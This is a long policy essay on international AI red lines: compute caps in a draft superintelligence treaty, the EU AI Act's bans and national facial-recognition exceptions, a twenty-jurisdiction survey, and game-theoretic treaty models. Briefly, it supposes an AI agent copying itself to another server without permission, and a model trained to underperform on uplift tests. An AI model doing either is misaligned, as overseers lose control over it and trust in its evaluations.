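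The limits apply to the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform during training. The draft prohibits training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone may train freely below 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of models that predate the treaty, so people could keep using those models but not greatly change them.

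Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, they would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Many existing models already exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ training operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴. According to Schwab and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI applies the term "frontier model" only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit. The technical body that runs the treaty could exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology.

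A limit on computation alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

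Article VIII therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. An international office would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Parties must not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Under the draft, work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. That condition could be hard to apply, because a chemist who learns to train a drug-discovery model with a tenth of the usual computation may have found a method that works for every other model too. The draft requires each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries.

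Parties would normally not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries that refused to join. These countries could still rent computing power in member countries under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could cut this off too. If one of these countries tried to build superintelligence, parties would start with measures such as sanctions under Article XII. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat a proportionate strike as aggression.

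Scher and colleagues present such strikes as self-defence under the UN Charter, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. But the promise not to retaliate binds only the countries that make it, and a treaty cannot remove the Charter's protection from a country that never joined it. International lawyers also disagree about how early a state may strike in self-defence.

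### How much each proposal leaves to states

The Call and the draft agreement would ban different things. Most of the Call's examples apply when someone releases or uses a system. The draft is meant to keep dangerous systems from being built and has almost nothing on use, so a government could score its citizens with an existing model and still comply fully. Under the Call's weapons example, a company could train a model of any size, provided it could show before release that the model gave no dangerous help.

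Under the Call, states would negotiate the bans, write them into national law, issue the licences and set the penalties. The draft agreement also relies on national laws and penalties, but gives most countries little say over what is forbidden. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would control changes to the training limits and to the definition of restricted research. Amendments to the treaty would also take effect once the Council's members agreed. Brazil, for example, could be bound by a ban it had never accepted, although the Vienna Convention's default rule is that an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects who holds power over AI and can respond quickly.

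A strict limit on training does not require that much centralisation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed the same ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, along with a ban on human-level AI. The draft has each party enforce the rules at home, lets it add its own, and leaves the creation of an international enforcement agency to later talks. More governments might accept those terms, but they would have less assurance that the others were complying.

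The Call and the superintelligence agreement could also be stages of one process. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they sketch a gradual route towards it, starting with a joint US–Chinese declaration. The declaration includes a commitment to avoid certain uses of AI, and that commitment is close to a short list of red lines.

### When governments agree only on the words

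The main objection to common red lines is that governments can agree on a phrase while disagreeing about what it means. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation that calls for prohibiting the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Call's organisers cite it as evidence that red lines already exist. But a government that checks every face in a railway station against a watchlist can sincerely support the recommendation if it regards the cameras as targeted policing. Because the recommendation is not binding, governments did not have to settle whether such a system counts as mass surveillance.

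More precise wording has its own drawback. The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether red lines would work. One warned: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the abstract risk behind it. The uplift trial has this problem because a developer could pass it by training the model to do badly on the chosen tasks while leaving it just as helpful with others.

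Proponents accept that the phrases are vague and think negotiators should make them precise. *AI governance through global red lines* suggests that a sharper definition or a list of special cases could make even "power-seeking" testable. The Call's organisers add that rival governments share an interest in preventing disasters that would cross their borders, so they have a reason to agree on precise terms.

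Scher and colleagues favor numerical limits because they prevent disputes over wording. They cite as precedent the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

The proponents' reply is more convincing for some domains than for others. Hardly any government wants strangers to be able to make a pathogen, so disputes over that ban would mostly be about tests and thresholds, on which negotiators can compromise. A ban on mass manipulation would be harder to agree on, because some governments run influence campaigns themselves and regard them as legitimate. More precise wording would reveal that disagreement but not resolve it. Even the draft agreement, which sets exact limits on training, relies on phrases such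 as "significantly increase" in its rules on research, and American and Chinese officials would have to interpret those phrases together.

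## What the European Union and individual countries have banned

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans the same AI practices in all 27 member states, with some exceptions for Denmark and Ireland. Because the Act is an EU regulation, national courts apply it directly, and governments cannot make reservations to individual bans. Countries outside the EU have either written their own bans or have none.

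### The list in Article 5

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*. They prohibit:

- using subliminal or deceptive techniques to push people into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or penalises them in an unrelated setting
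- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database
- inferring emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people in public places in real time for police purposes, with exceptions

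Several of these bans resemble those listed in the first draft of the Council of Europe's convention and later dropped. EU members make up more than half of the Council of Europe, so most of its member governments have accepted within the EU the kind of ban they left out of the wider treaty.

Qualifiers in the bans limit what they cover. Police may not predict crime "solely" from profiles, but they may use AI to support an officer's assessment of evidence about a particular suspect. The ban on live identification covers only use, so a company may still sell the software.

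Under Article 99, a company that breaks one of the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. But each member state decides whether to fine its own public authorities, and how heavily, so a police force that scans a crowd illegally may face no fine.

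The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A company can therefore build an office emotion reader in its laboratory, but it cannot test it on staff in a real workplace. Systems made solely for scientific research stay exempt even once in use. Article 5 therefore contains no research ban like the one proposed in the draft agreement on superintelligence. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

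### Two bans added in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to the list. One covers systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The regulation entered into force in July 2026, but the bans were set to take effect only on 2 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

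People who use a system break the new rules only if they are trying to make the forbidden material. A company that releases a system breaks them if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Suppose a company releases an image generator for advertising agencies. If users can upload a photo of a colleague and regularly get a nude version just by asking, and nothing filters the request or the result, the release is illegal. If the company blocks such requests as well as current techniques allow and fixes the bypasses that people report, the release is legal, even though the underlying model could still make the picture. Retraining the model to remove the safeguards is probably a "significant technical modification", in which case the company would not be in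 breach if a user did this.

This comes close to a capability ban, but with a less demanding standard of proof. The company's safeguards have to prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but the company does not have to show that its system will never produce the banned material. Negotiators could borrow this drafting for a ban on help with bioweapons, although "sufficiently" would have to mean something much stricter for bioweapons than for images. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that the ban on intimate images and abuse material should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images.

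Even the ban on child abuse material leaves some national discretion. It does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, which protects people with a legitimate reason to handle such material. The recitals give the example of testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. Testers may therefore have firmer protection in some member states than in others.

The recitals justify the additions by citing the "deployment and widespread use" of these systems since legislators adopted the Act in 2024, which means the EU banned them after they had hurt many people.

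### Live facial recognition, where each member chooses

By default, the AI Act bans live facial recognition by police, but each member state may permit it in three situations. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the first is searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. The third is searching for a suspect in certain serious crimes, if national law punishes the crime with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

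Even in these situations, a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start using the system and apply for approval within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system, and two trained people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Each exception applies only in member states that pass a law allowing it, so the ban is complete wherever no such law exists. The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, leaves a country without a ban unless its government adopts one. EU member states can also go further than the EU requires. *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a guide from the digital rights network EDRi, notes that they may forbid police from running face searches on recorded footage, or extend the limits to private companies.

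Sweden has chosen to use all three exceptions. Its law took effect on 1 July 2026, and according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police may use real-time facial recognition only if "absolutely necessary" to locate or identify a specific person. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* connects the decision to gang violence, including shootings that had killed 23 bystanders in three years. Supporters of national discretion have this sort of local circumstance in mind.

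The Swedish law also shows how a common condition can be open to dispute. A prosecutor can issue the permit, but in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to phone records. Someone will probably ask whether the same reasoning applies to cameras.

Germany and Italy have moved in the same direction. According to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*, the Bundestag voted in July 2026 to let the federal police use live facial recognition, but too few members were present for the decision to be final. Critics expected a challenge in the Constitutional Court, according to DW. The state of Hesse was already using live identification around Frankfurt's railway station in summer 2025, which a Bundestag paper describes as a breach in the dam.

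Italy's cabinet gave final approval to its own rules on 4 August 2026. They allow live identification in exceptional cases, for limited periods and with a judge's prior authorisation, according to *Italian AI Act decrees*, a summary by the consultancy noze. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore complained that the draft was unclear about when police could keep images they had collected without the required authorisation.

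These examples may make member states seem more eager to use the cameras than they are. A government that is content with the default ban has no reason to pass a law, so it doesn't make the news.

The EU's common rules limit what countries can allow. Police may not scan a street for shoplifters in any country that the ban binds. But the limit depends partly on national law, because each country sets its own prison sentences. A parliament could let police scan for suspects in a listed offence by raising its maximum sentence from three years to four. National law also determines whether looking for a missing person is police work. In countries that treat it as an administrative matter, the ban does not apply, and general data-protection law governs the search.

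The AI Act's bans on police use of live identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime prediction do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where it has joined the related EU rules on police cooperation. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that these three bans rely on the EU's power over data protection, while most of Article 5 relies on its power to regulate the internal market. Older protocols to the EU treaties give Denmark and Ireland special terms for police matters, which here have much the same effect as a reservation.

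Hungary has tested whether the EU's limits on facial recognition will be enforced. In March 2025 it passed laws that let police use the technology to monitor Pride events. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* argues that they violate Article 5 of the AI Act. Attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes that the article's exceptions cover, so Hungary's best defence is probably that the police match faces afterwards rather than live. That defence is weak if the matching is quick, because the Act's definition of "real time" includes any identification without significant delay.

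The European Commission could take Hungary to the Court of Justice. But Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule* reports that the Commission had been unresponsive and that many member states had missed the deadline for naming a national regulator. The EU has its own court and can fine companies. If it still struggles to hold a member state to a ban on police cameras, such a ban would be even harder to enforce through an ordinary treaty.

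### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

Schwab and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of what governments ban when they have a choice. In June and July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of 19 countries and the EU for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They worked from the original texts, asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction, and recorded a rule as absent only after completing a predefined search. They found 101 documents containing 127 prohibitions.

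The study is a draft working paper, and its percentages do not describe the world as a whole because the researchers picked jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages they could read. They excluded the United States, China, and everything on defence and national security. A language model helped extract about 80% of the records, though a researcher checked each one against the source. The researchers gave a line in a non-binding ethics charter the same weight as a criminal statute in their counts.

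Most importantly, a rule counts only if it addresses general-purpose AI or a risk specific to it. An ordinary law against making biological weapons does not count, even though it applies to someone who makes one with a chatbot's help.

Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 address a use of AI and 24 address a capability. The other 13 address an outcome and forbid a harmful result however it comes about. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates accounts for ten of the 24 capability bans, but its national instruments are all non-binding. No prohibition in the sample takes effect at a measurable level of capability.

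Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% specify no means of detecting a breach. Most of the rest rely on the regulated company or agency to monitor itself, and only about eight identify an outside monitor. Twenty-seven of the 39 absolute bans specify no means of detection, compared with about half of the other prohibitions.

A ban that names no means of detection is less of a problem when people are likely to report the harm. Laws against murder do not name one either, because someone usually reports a death, and a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online can go to the police. But a model can become able to help design a virus without anyone noticing, so a ban on that capability depends much more on someone having a duty to check for it.

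Bans are rarest for the gravest risks. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. The prohibitions concentrate on manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only 43% fall within the six domains that the Global Call's organisers consider most widely agreed on. Article 5's surveillance bans, the largest body of binding prohibitions in the sample, mostly fall outside those domains.

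Where countries do address a grave risk, they do not mean the same thing by it. Schwab and colleagues found four incompatible ways of restricting loss of control over AI. Suppose an AI agent copies itself to a second server, without asking, to finish a task faster. The four texts would probably treat it as follows:

| Source of the rule | What it restricts | The agent that copies itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
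| Emirati ethics documents | AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people | No breach, unless it deceives someone |
| New South Wales assessment framework | Self-replication, and systems without a real-time kill switch | Likely breach, if a state agency runs it |
| India's 2025 governance guidelines | Critical actions without human approval | Depends on whether copying is "critical" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers going ahead despite an unacceptable risk | Depends on the developer's earlier risk assessment |

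A treaty could not simply merge these rules. They have different triggers, and the Australian rule binds state agencies while the EU rule binds companies that signed the code. Negotiators would have to start again from the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

Some countries with few formal bans may be stricter in practice than in law. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there read ministry guidance as an instruction to "obey".

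### China and the United States

Most leading AI developers are in China or the United States, so those two countries' laws matter more for the gravest risks than the laws of the other twenty jurisdictions combined.

China's main prohibitions concern content. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, forbid, among other things, generating material that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or obscenity. The measures do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, forbid using AI to make fake news.

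China also restricts facial recognition. Measures in force since June 2025 prohibit face-scanning equipment in hotel rooms, public bathrooms, changing rooms and toilets. They exempt research and the training of algorithms. Cameras in other public places must be necessary for public security, which gives the police far more discretion than the EU's three exceptions do.

Much of the relevant federal law in the United States punishes what people do with AI. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person, including AI-generated ones, without that person's consent. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an older robocall law, which requires consent for calls that use them.

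US states have gone further. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. It also bans social scoring by government; the EU's ban also covers private bodies. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but does not prohibit any level of capability.

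The EU, the United States and China all object to fake intimate images, but they regulate different conduct. The EU prohibits releasing an image generator without adequate safeguards. US federal law punishes the person who publishes the image. China bans obscene output and requires services that edit faces to prompt users to get the subject's consent. A developer could probably satisfy all three by following the EU's rule and adding a consent notice and a broader content filter, so for this harm the differences mostly affect the cost of compliance.

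None of these Chinese or American laws bans training a model above a certain size or releasing a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

### Why the gravest risks have so few bans

Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice largely cannot serve as the basis for an international agreement on red lines. They suggest that bans are more common where legislators could build on existing criminal or online safety law.

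That works for loss of control, which earlier legislators had no reason to address, but less well for bioweapons or hacking, which are already crimes in many countries. Legislators may have seen no need to ban those separately for AI. General law can also be effective against AI companies. Italy's data-protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023 without any AI-specific ban.

But criminal law is mostly aimed at people who intend harm or knowingly help. US federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, or to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending or knowing that they will use it for violence. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people normally has neither that intent nor that knowledge. China's criminal code is similarly limited on cyberattacks. It punishes people who supply tools made specifically for breaking into computers, or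 who supply any tool knowing that the recipient will use it to break in. Releasing a general-purpose model that is very good at hacking fits neither description. In each case the attacker would be guilty, but releasing the model, which is what a capability ban is meant to control, would usually be legal.

Governments might also have good reasons to delay bans. A ban written in 2023 could have described models that were obsolete by the time it took effect, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a model helps someone do something dangerous. In the meantime, risk-management duties may work better than a ban. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and its AI Office can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The EU presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, with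 two further conditions, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face these duties in the EU but not in Korea.

Waiting makes sense only if governments use the time to learn what to ban and prepare to act on it. They have done some of this. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. Enforcing a ban on help with bioweapons would probably require uplift trials, but Schwab and colleagues found just two provisions that mention them, in the EU's code of practice and a British document.

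Another possible reason most countries in the sample lack bans is that a national ban would achieve little. If Switzerland banned models that can help make a pathogen, the ban would apply to no leading developer, and the models would still be available across the border. The United States and China could stop their developers from releasing such models, so they have much less of an excuse for not banning them.

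## When one country's permission puts others at risk

A Swiss ban on models that can help make a pathogen would do little for the Swiss if other countries allowed them, but a Swiss ban on live facial recognition would protect everyone in a Swiss street, whatever the French police did. Economists use this difference to judge which level of government should make a decision. The government of a place should decide when the effects stay there, but the decision should include everyone affected when the effects cross borders.

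The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard version of this test in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972) for local and central governments within a country. It also applies fairly well to treaties, except that no central government exists to make the joint decisions.

### Harms that stay at home

Oates's decentralisation theorem is about public goods, such as parks or street lighting. It assumes that each good benefits only the people of one area and costs the same whichever level of government provides it. If local governments choose what is best for their own residents, the result is at least as good as any uniform level a central government could set, and better if areas want different amounts. The same reasoning applies to bans, since a single rule may suit one population but not another.

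In a hypothetical example, ten countries must each decide whether to let their police use live facial recognition. Each gains 3, in some common unit, from permitting it because the police catch more suspects. The harm is mostly lost privacy and falls only on the country's own residents. Six countries value that harm at 1, while the other four, whose residents have worse memories of police surveillance, value it at 5.

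If each country chooses for itself, the six permit the cameras and have a net gain of 2 each, while the four ban them and get 0, for a total of 12. A common ban yields a total of 0. If every country had to permit the cameras, the total would be 4, because the four would lose 2 each. National choice gives the highest total here, and with other numbers it would still do at least as well as any uniform rule, as long as the harm stays within the country that permits the cameras and each government weighs it properly.

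Governments do not always give proper weight to harm to their own residents. Oates assumed that governments know what their residents want and try to provide it, but a government that uses surveillance cameras against the opposition counts the benefit to itself and ignores the harm. A common ban could then help residents even if the harm stays within one country. This argument rests on human rights, and its supporters have to persuade the same governments whose conduct they want to restrict.

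### Harms that cross borders

Suppose the same ten countries decide whether companies may release AI models that are very good at breaking into computers. A country that permits this gains 3 in sales and jobs. But attackers anywhere can use the models, so for each country that permits release, every country loses 1, including the one that gave permission.

A government deciding alone weighs the gain of 3 against its own share of the harm, 1, and permits the release for a net gain to itself of 2. When every other government does the same, each country ends up with 3 minus 10, or −7. A common ban would have left each at 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by permitting, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if none had permitted.

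Many AI activities do some harm at home and some abroad. Suppose that permitting facial recognition also does a small harm, the spillover, to every other country, perhaps because developers train the software on foreigners' photographs. Six countries still permit it and each harms nine others, so the total under national choice is 12 minus 54 times the spillover. Once the spillover exceeds about 0.22, a common ban gives a better total. That threshold is less than a tenth of what a country gains by permitting, so a harm too small for any one government to object to can justify a common ban if it falls on enough countries.

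Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for a joint decision, as Koethenbuerger showed in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007). If local governments would provide more of a public good than a central one, larger spillovers mean that residents benefit more from what other areas provide. Similarly, one country's strict AI rules can also protect foreigners, for example because its companies sell the same safe product everywhere. A treaty that replaced those rules with weaker common ones would leave everyone less protected. This is a good reason to let parties add stricter bans.

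### Why a common ban is hard to sustain

All ten countries would gain from a common ban on the hacking models, but nobody can force them to join one. So the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) developed the theory for environmental treaties, and *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) uses a version simple enough to fit the ten-country example.

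In that version, treaty members decide together and count the harm they do to each other, but not the harm to outsiders. With three members, each permission gives one member a benefit of 3 and harms the three of them by 3 in total, so they gain nothing from a ban. With a fourth member, the total harm rises to 4, which is more than the benefit, so they ban the release.

| Countries in the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
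| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | −7 | – |
| Four | −6 | −3 | −7 |
| Five | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Ten | 0 | – | 2 |

Only the treaty of four is stable. If one member leaves, the other three have no reason to keep the ban, so all ten countries permit the release and the country that left drops from −6 to −7. An outsider that joined would drop from −3 to −5. In a larger treaty, a member can gain 2 by leaving because the remaining members will keep the ban. The treaty of four raises the combined total from −70 to −42, which is 40% of the possible improvement, but countries outside it do better than members, at −3 each compared with −6.

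The number four depends on the strong assumptions that countries are identical and know all the payoffs, that harms simply add up, and that nobody pays anyone else to join. It also assumes that three members who gain nothing from the ban would drop it. In another of Barrett's examples, published by the UN's food agency, the FAO, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Three join the treaty and achieve about 12% of the possible gain. With other cost curves, anywhere from none to all of the countries join, but *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes two or three members as the typical result when countries have no extra incentive to join.

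Barrett finds that a treaty can retain nearly every country only when it achieves little. When permitting the release is worth 3, the ban is worth 7 to each country and only four will join. If permission were worth 9.5 instead, all ten would keep the ban, because the remaining nine would abandon it as soon as one left. But universal permission would leave each country at −0.5, so the ban would be worth only 0.5 to each of them.

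A penalty of more than 2 for permitting the release would solve the problem. It would outweigh the private net gain, so every country would ban the release whatever the others did, and each would get 0.

The main difficulty is making the penalty believable. In theory, the fear of retaliation can sustain cooperation among any number of patient players who deal with each other repeatedly, as countries do for decades. But suppose nine countries threaten to lift their own bans if the tenth permits the release. Carrying out the threat would take each of the nine from −1 to −7, so they would be strongly tempted not to retaliate. Barrett argues that since governments can always renegotiate, a threat works only if the countries making it would still want to carry it out.

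Trade restrictions may be more believable because they can target the offender. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to limit trade in AI products with countries outside a treaty. Such limits can also hurt the countries that impose them. In the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), sanctions on outsiders can keep every country in the treaty, but they help less when members bear part of the losses.

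Barrett (1999) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a penalty that makes countries join an agreement will also make them comply. The worst a member can do is behave as if it had left, so a penalty large enough to deter leaving will also deter cheating. This assumes that other members notice the cheating, which is far from certain with AI.

Real countries also differ in what they can build. Suppose only two of the ten host companies that can build the hacking models. If both permit the release, each gets 3 minus 2, or 1, and the other eight lose 2 each. Both hosts prefer this to a ban, so talks between the two would not produce one. The other eight could pay each host slightly more than 1 to stop and still be much better off, though each would rather let the others pay. The United States and China are in roughly the position of the two hosts, at least for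 harms they can tolerate.

### When any one country can cause a disaster

The harms from hacking models accumulate, but some disasters would be catastrophic even if they happened only once. Suppose every country that permits a certain kind of AI development has a 1% chance each year of causing a worldwide catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If ten countries permit it and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, in a year and 63% over ten years. If nine of them ban it, the chance falls to 1% in a year and 9.6% over ten years. The bans remove most of the risk, but the country that still permits the development exposes everyone to the risk that remains.

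This calculation assumes that the last country takes on no extra projects, but leakage can make that assumption false. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes carbon leakage. When only some countries cut emissions, polluting industries gain an advantage in the others, and emissions there rise. If AI developers in the nine countries all moved their projects to the tenth and were no more careful there, the yearly risk would return to 9.6%. A company can move a project fairly easily by renting computers abroad, and its researchers may move too.

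Leakage is just as damaging to a small treaty against ordinary harms. If more than a quarter of the banned activity moved to outsiders, the four members in the hacking example would be worse off than with no treaty, because they would have given up their gains while suffering most of the same attacks.

Leakage can also make penalties more believable. Barrett thinks this is the main reason countries believed that members of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer would enforce its trade restrictions. Members worried that production would shift to non-members, so blocking trade with them was in members' own interest.

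Racing can erase the benefit of a ban even if no project moves abroad. A developer that fears a rival will finish first may skip precautions. If five of the ten countries ban the dangerous work, the yearly risk should fall to 4.9%. But if each of the other five doubles its own risk to 2% by racing to get ahead, the total is 9.6% again.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how restraint by a single country can backfire. In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's ideas, but it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Gan takes many of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses others for illustration, so the results show how the risks interact rather than how large they are.

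In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A rule that caps the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most at the end, when the models are most dangerous, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up.

A country can sometimes reduce the global risk by acting alone. If the leader pauses for 12 months near the start and spends the time on safety research, the risk falls to 29%, nearly as low as the 27% when both countries pause. But the leader can pause for only 12 months before the follower overtakes it. Together, the two countries could pause for 24 months and cut the risk to 7%.

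That last figure holds only if whichever country finishes first can end the danger from the other. If the follower carries on until it finishes too, the risk after the same joint pause is 79%. A temporary ban may therefore achieve very little unless it changes what both countries do afterwards.

### When rivals would agree to stop

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country prefers to permit the activity whatever the others do. This may not hold for AI systems that could destroy the country that builds them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), about the race to build AI that matches people at most tasks, argues that the winner would also face large risks. Its payoff table gives each country 5 if neither races, but only 3 to a country that races alone. With those numbers, neither country has any reason to break a pause that it trusts the other to keep. But the numbers are assumptions. A general who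 thinks the winner would dominate the world for a century might replace the 3 with an 8, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out how large the risk of disaster must be to change behaviour. They model two companies and suggest the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can race at full speed or slow down to the pace at which safety research advances. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

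In one of their examples, safety advances half as fast as AI can. A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds half a unit of speed. If both companies race, each one's profit growth rises by 0.5, so racing together is worth the risk when the disaster rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both would prefer to slow down together, but a company whose rival always races will race too, because its own extra speed adds 1 to its profit growth. Both racing and restraint are stable in this range. Above 1, racing isn't worth the risk even against a rival that always races, so only restraint is stable.

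An agreement could help most in the middle range, where two companies can be stuck in a race that neither wants. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain there, because the longer a company can keep a new model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts. Restraint also depends on where the companies start. If AI is already far ahead of safety, the leader may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

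Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion for two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. If losing control would do enough harm compared with the benefit of winning, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm would be smaller, each state may pause only if it trusts the other to, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The researchers assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys they admit are uncertain. Two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

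In their model, the two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Gan also finds that agreements between near equals are harder to sustain, though for a different reason. In Gan's model, each country would like to advance secretly while the other pauses, so both have to pay for monitoring. The agreement holds only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

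The amount of monitoring needed grows with time. Chips keep accumulating during a pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. A follower that cheats from the start needs 12 months to catch a paused leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost keeps the agreement viable until about month 32. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and the agreement is never viable at the original monitoring cost.

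Extreme danger can also undermine an agreement. When Gan puts the scenario's 80% risk into the bargaining model, a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart such a deadly race. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, like the threat by nine countries to lift their own bans. The leader's threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

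These models suggest that negotiators should judge a draft partly by how much the first country to break it would gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends looking for the agreement that would least improve that country's chance of winning the race. A ban on releasing dangerous AI models may do badly on this test, because a company could keep building them in private and be ready to release them the day the treaty collapsed.

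### Which AI activities cross borders

Applied to some of the activities that people want to ban, the economic test gives roughly these answers:

| Activity | Who bears the harm | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police use of live facial recognition, or scoring citizens | Mostly the country's own residents | Each country |
| Scraping the internet for faces | Anyone with a photograph online | Countries jointly |
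| Making fake intimate images | One victim at a time, often at home but sometimes abroad | Each country, with help across borders |
| Running influence campaigns against foreign voters | Almost entirely people abroad | Countries jointly |
| Releasing a model that is very good at hacking | Many countries, with harms that add up | Countries jointly |
| Releasing a model that helps make a pathogen | Possibly everyone at once | Countries jointly, with as few outsiders as possible |
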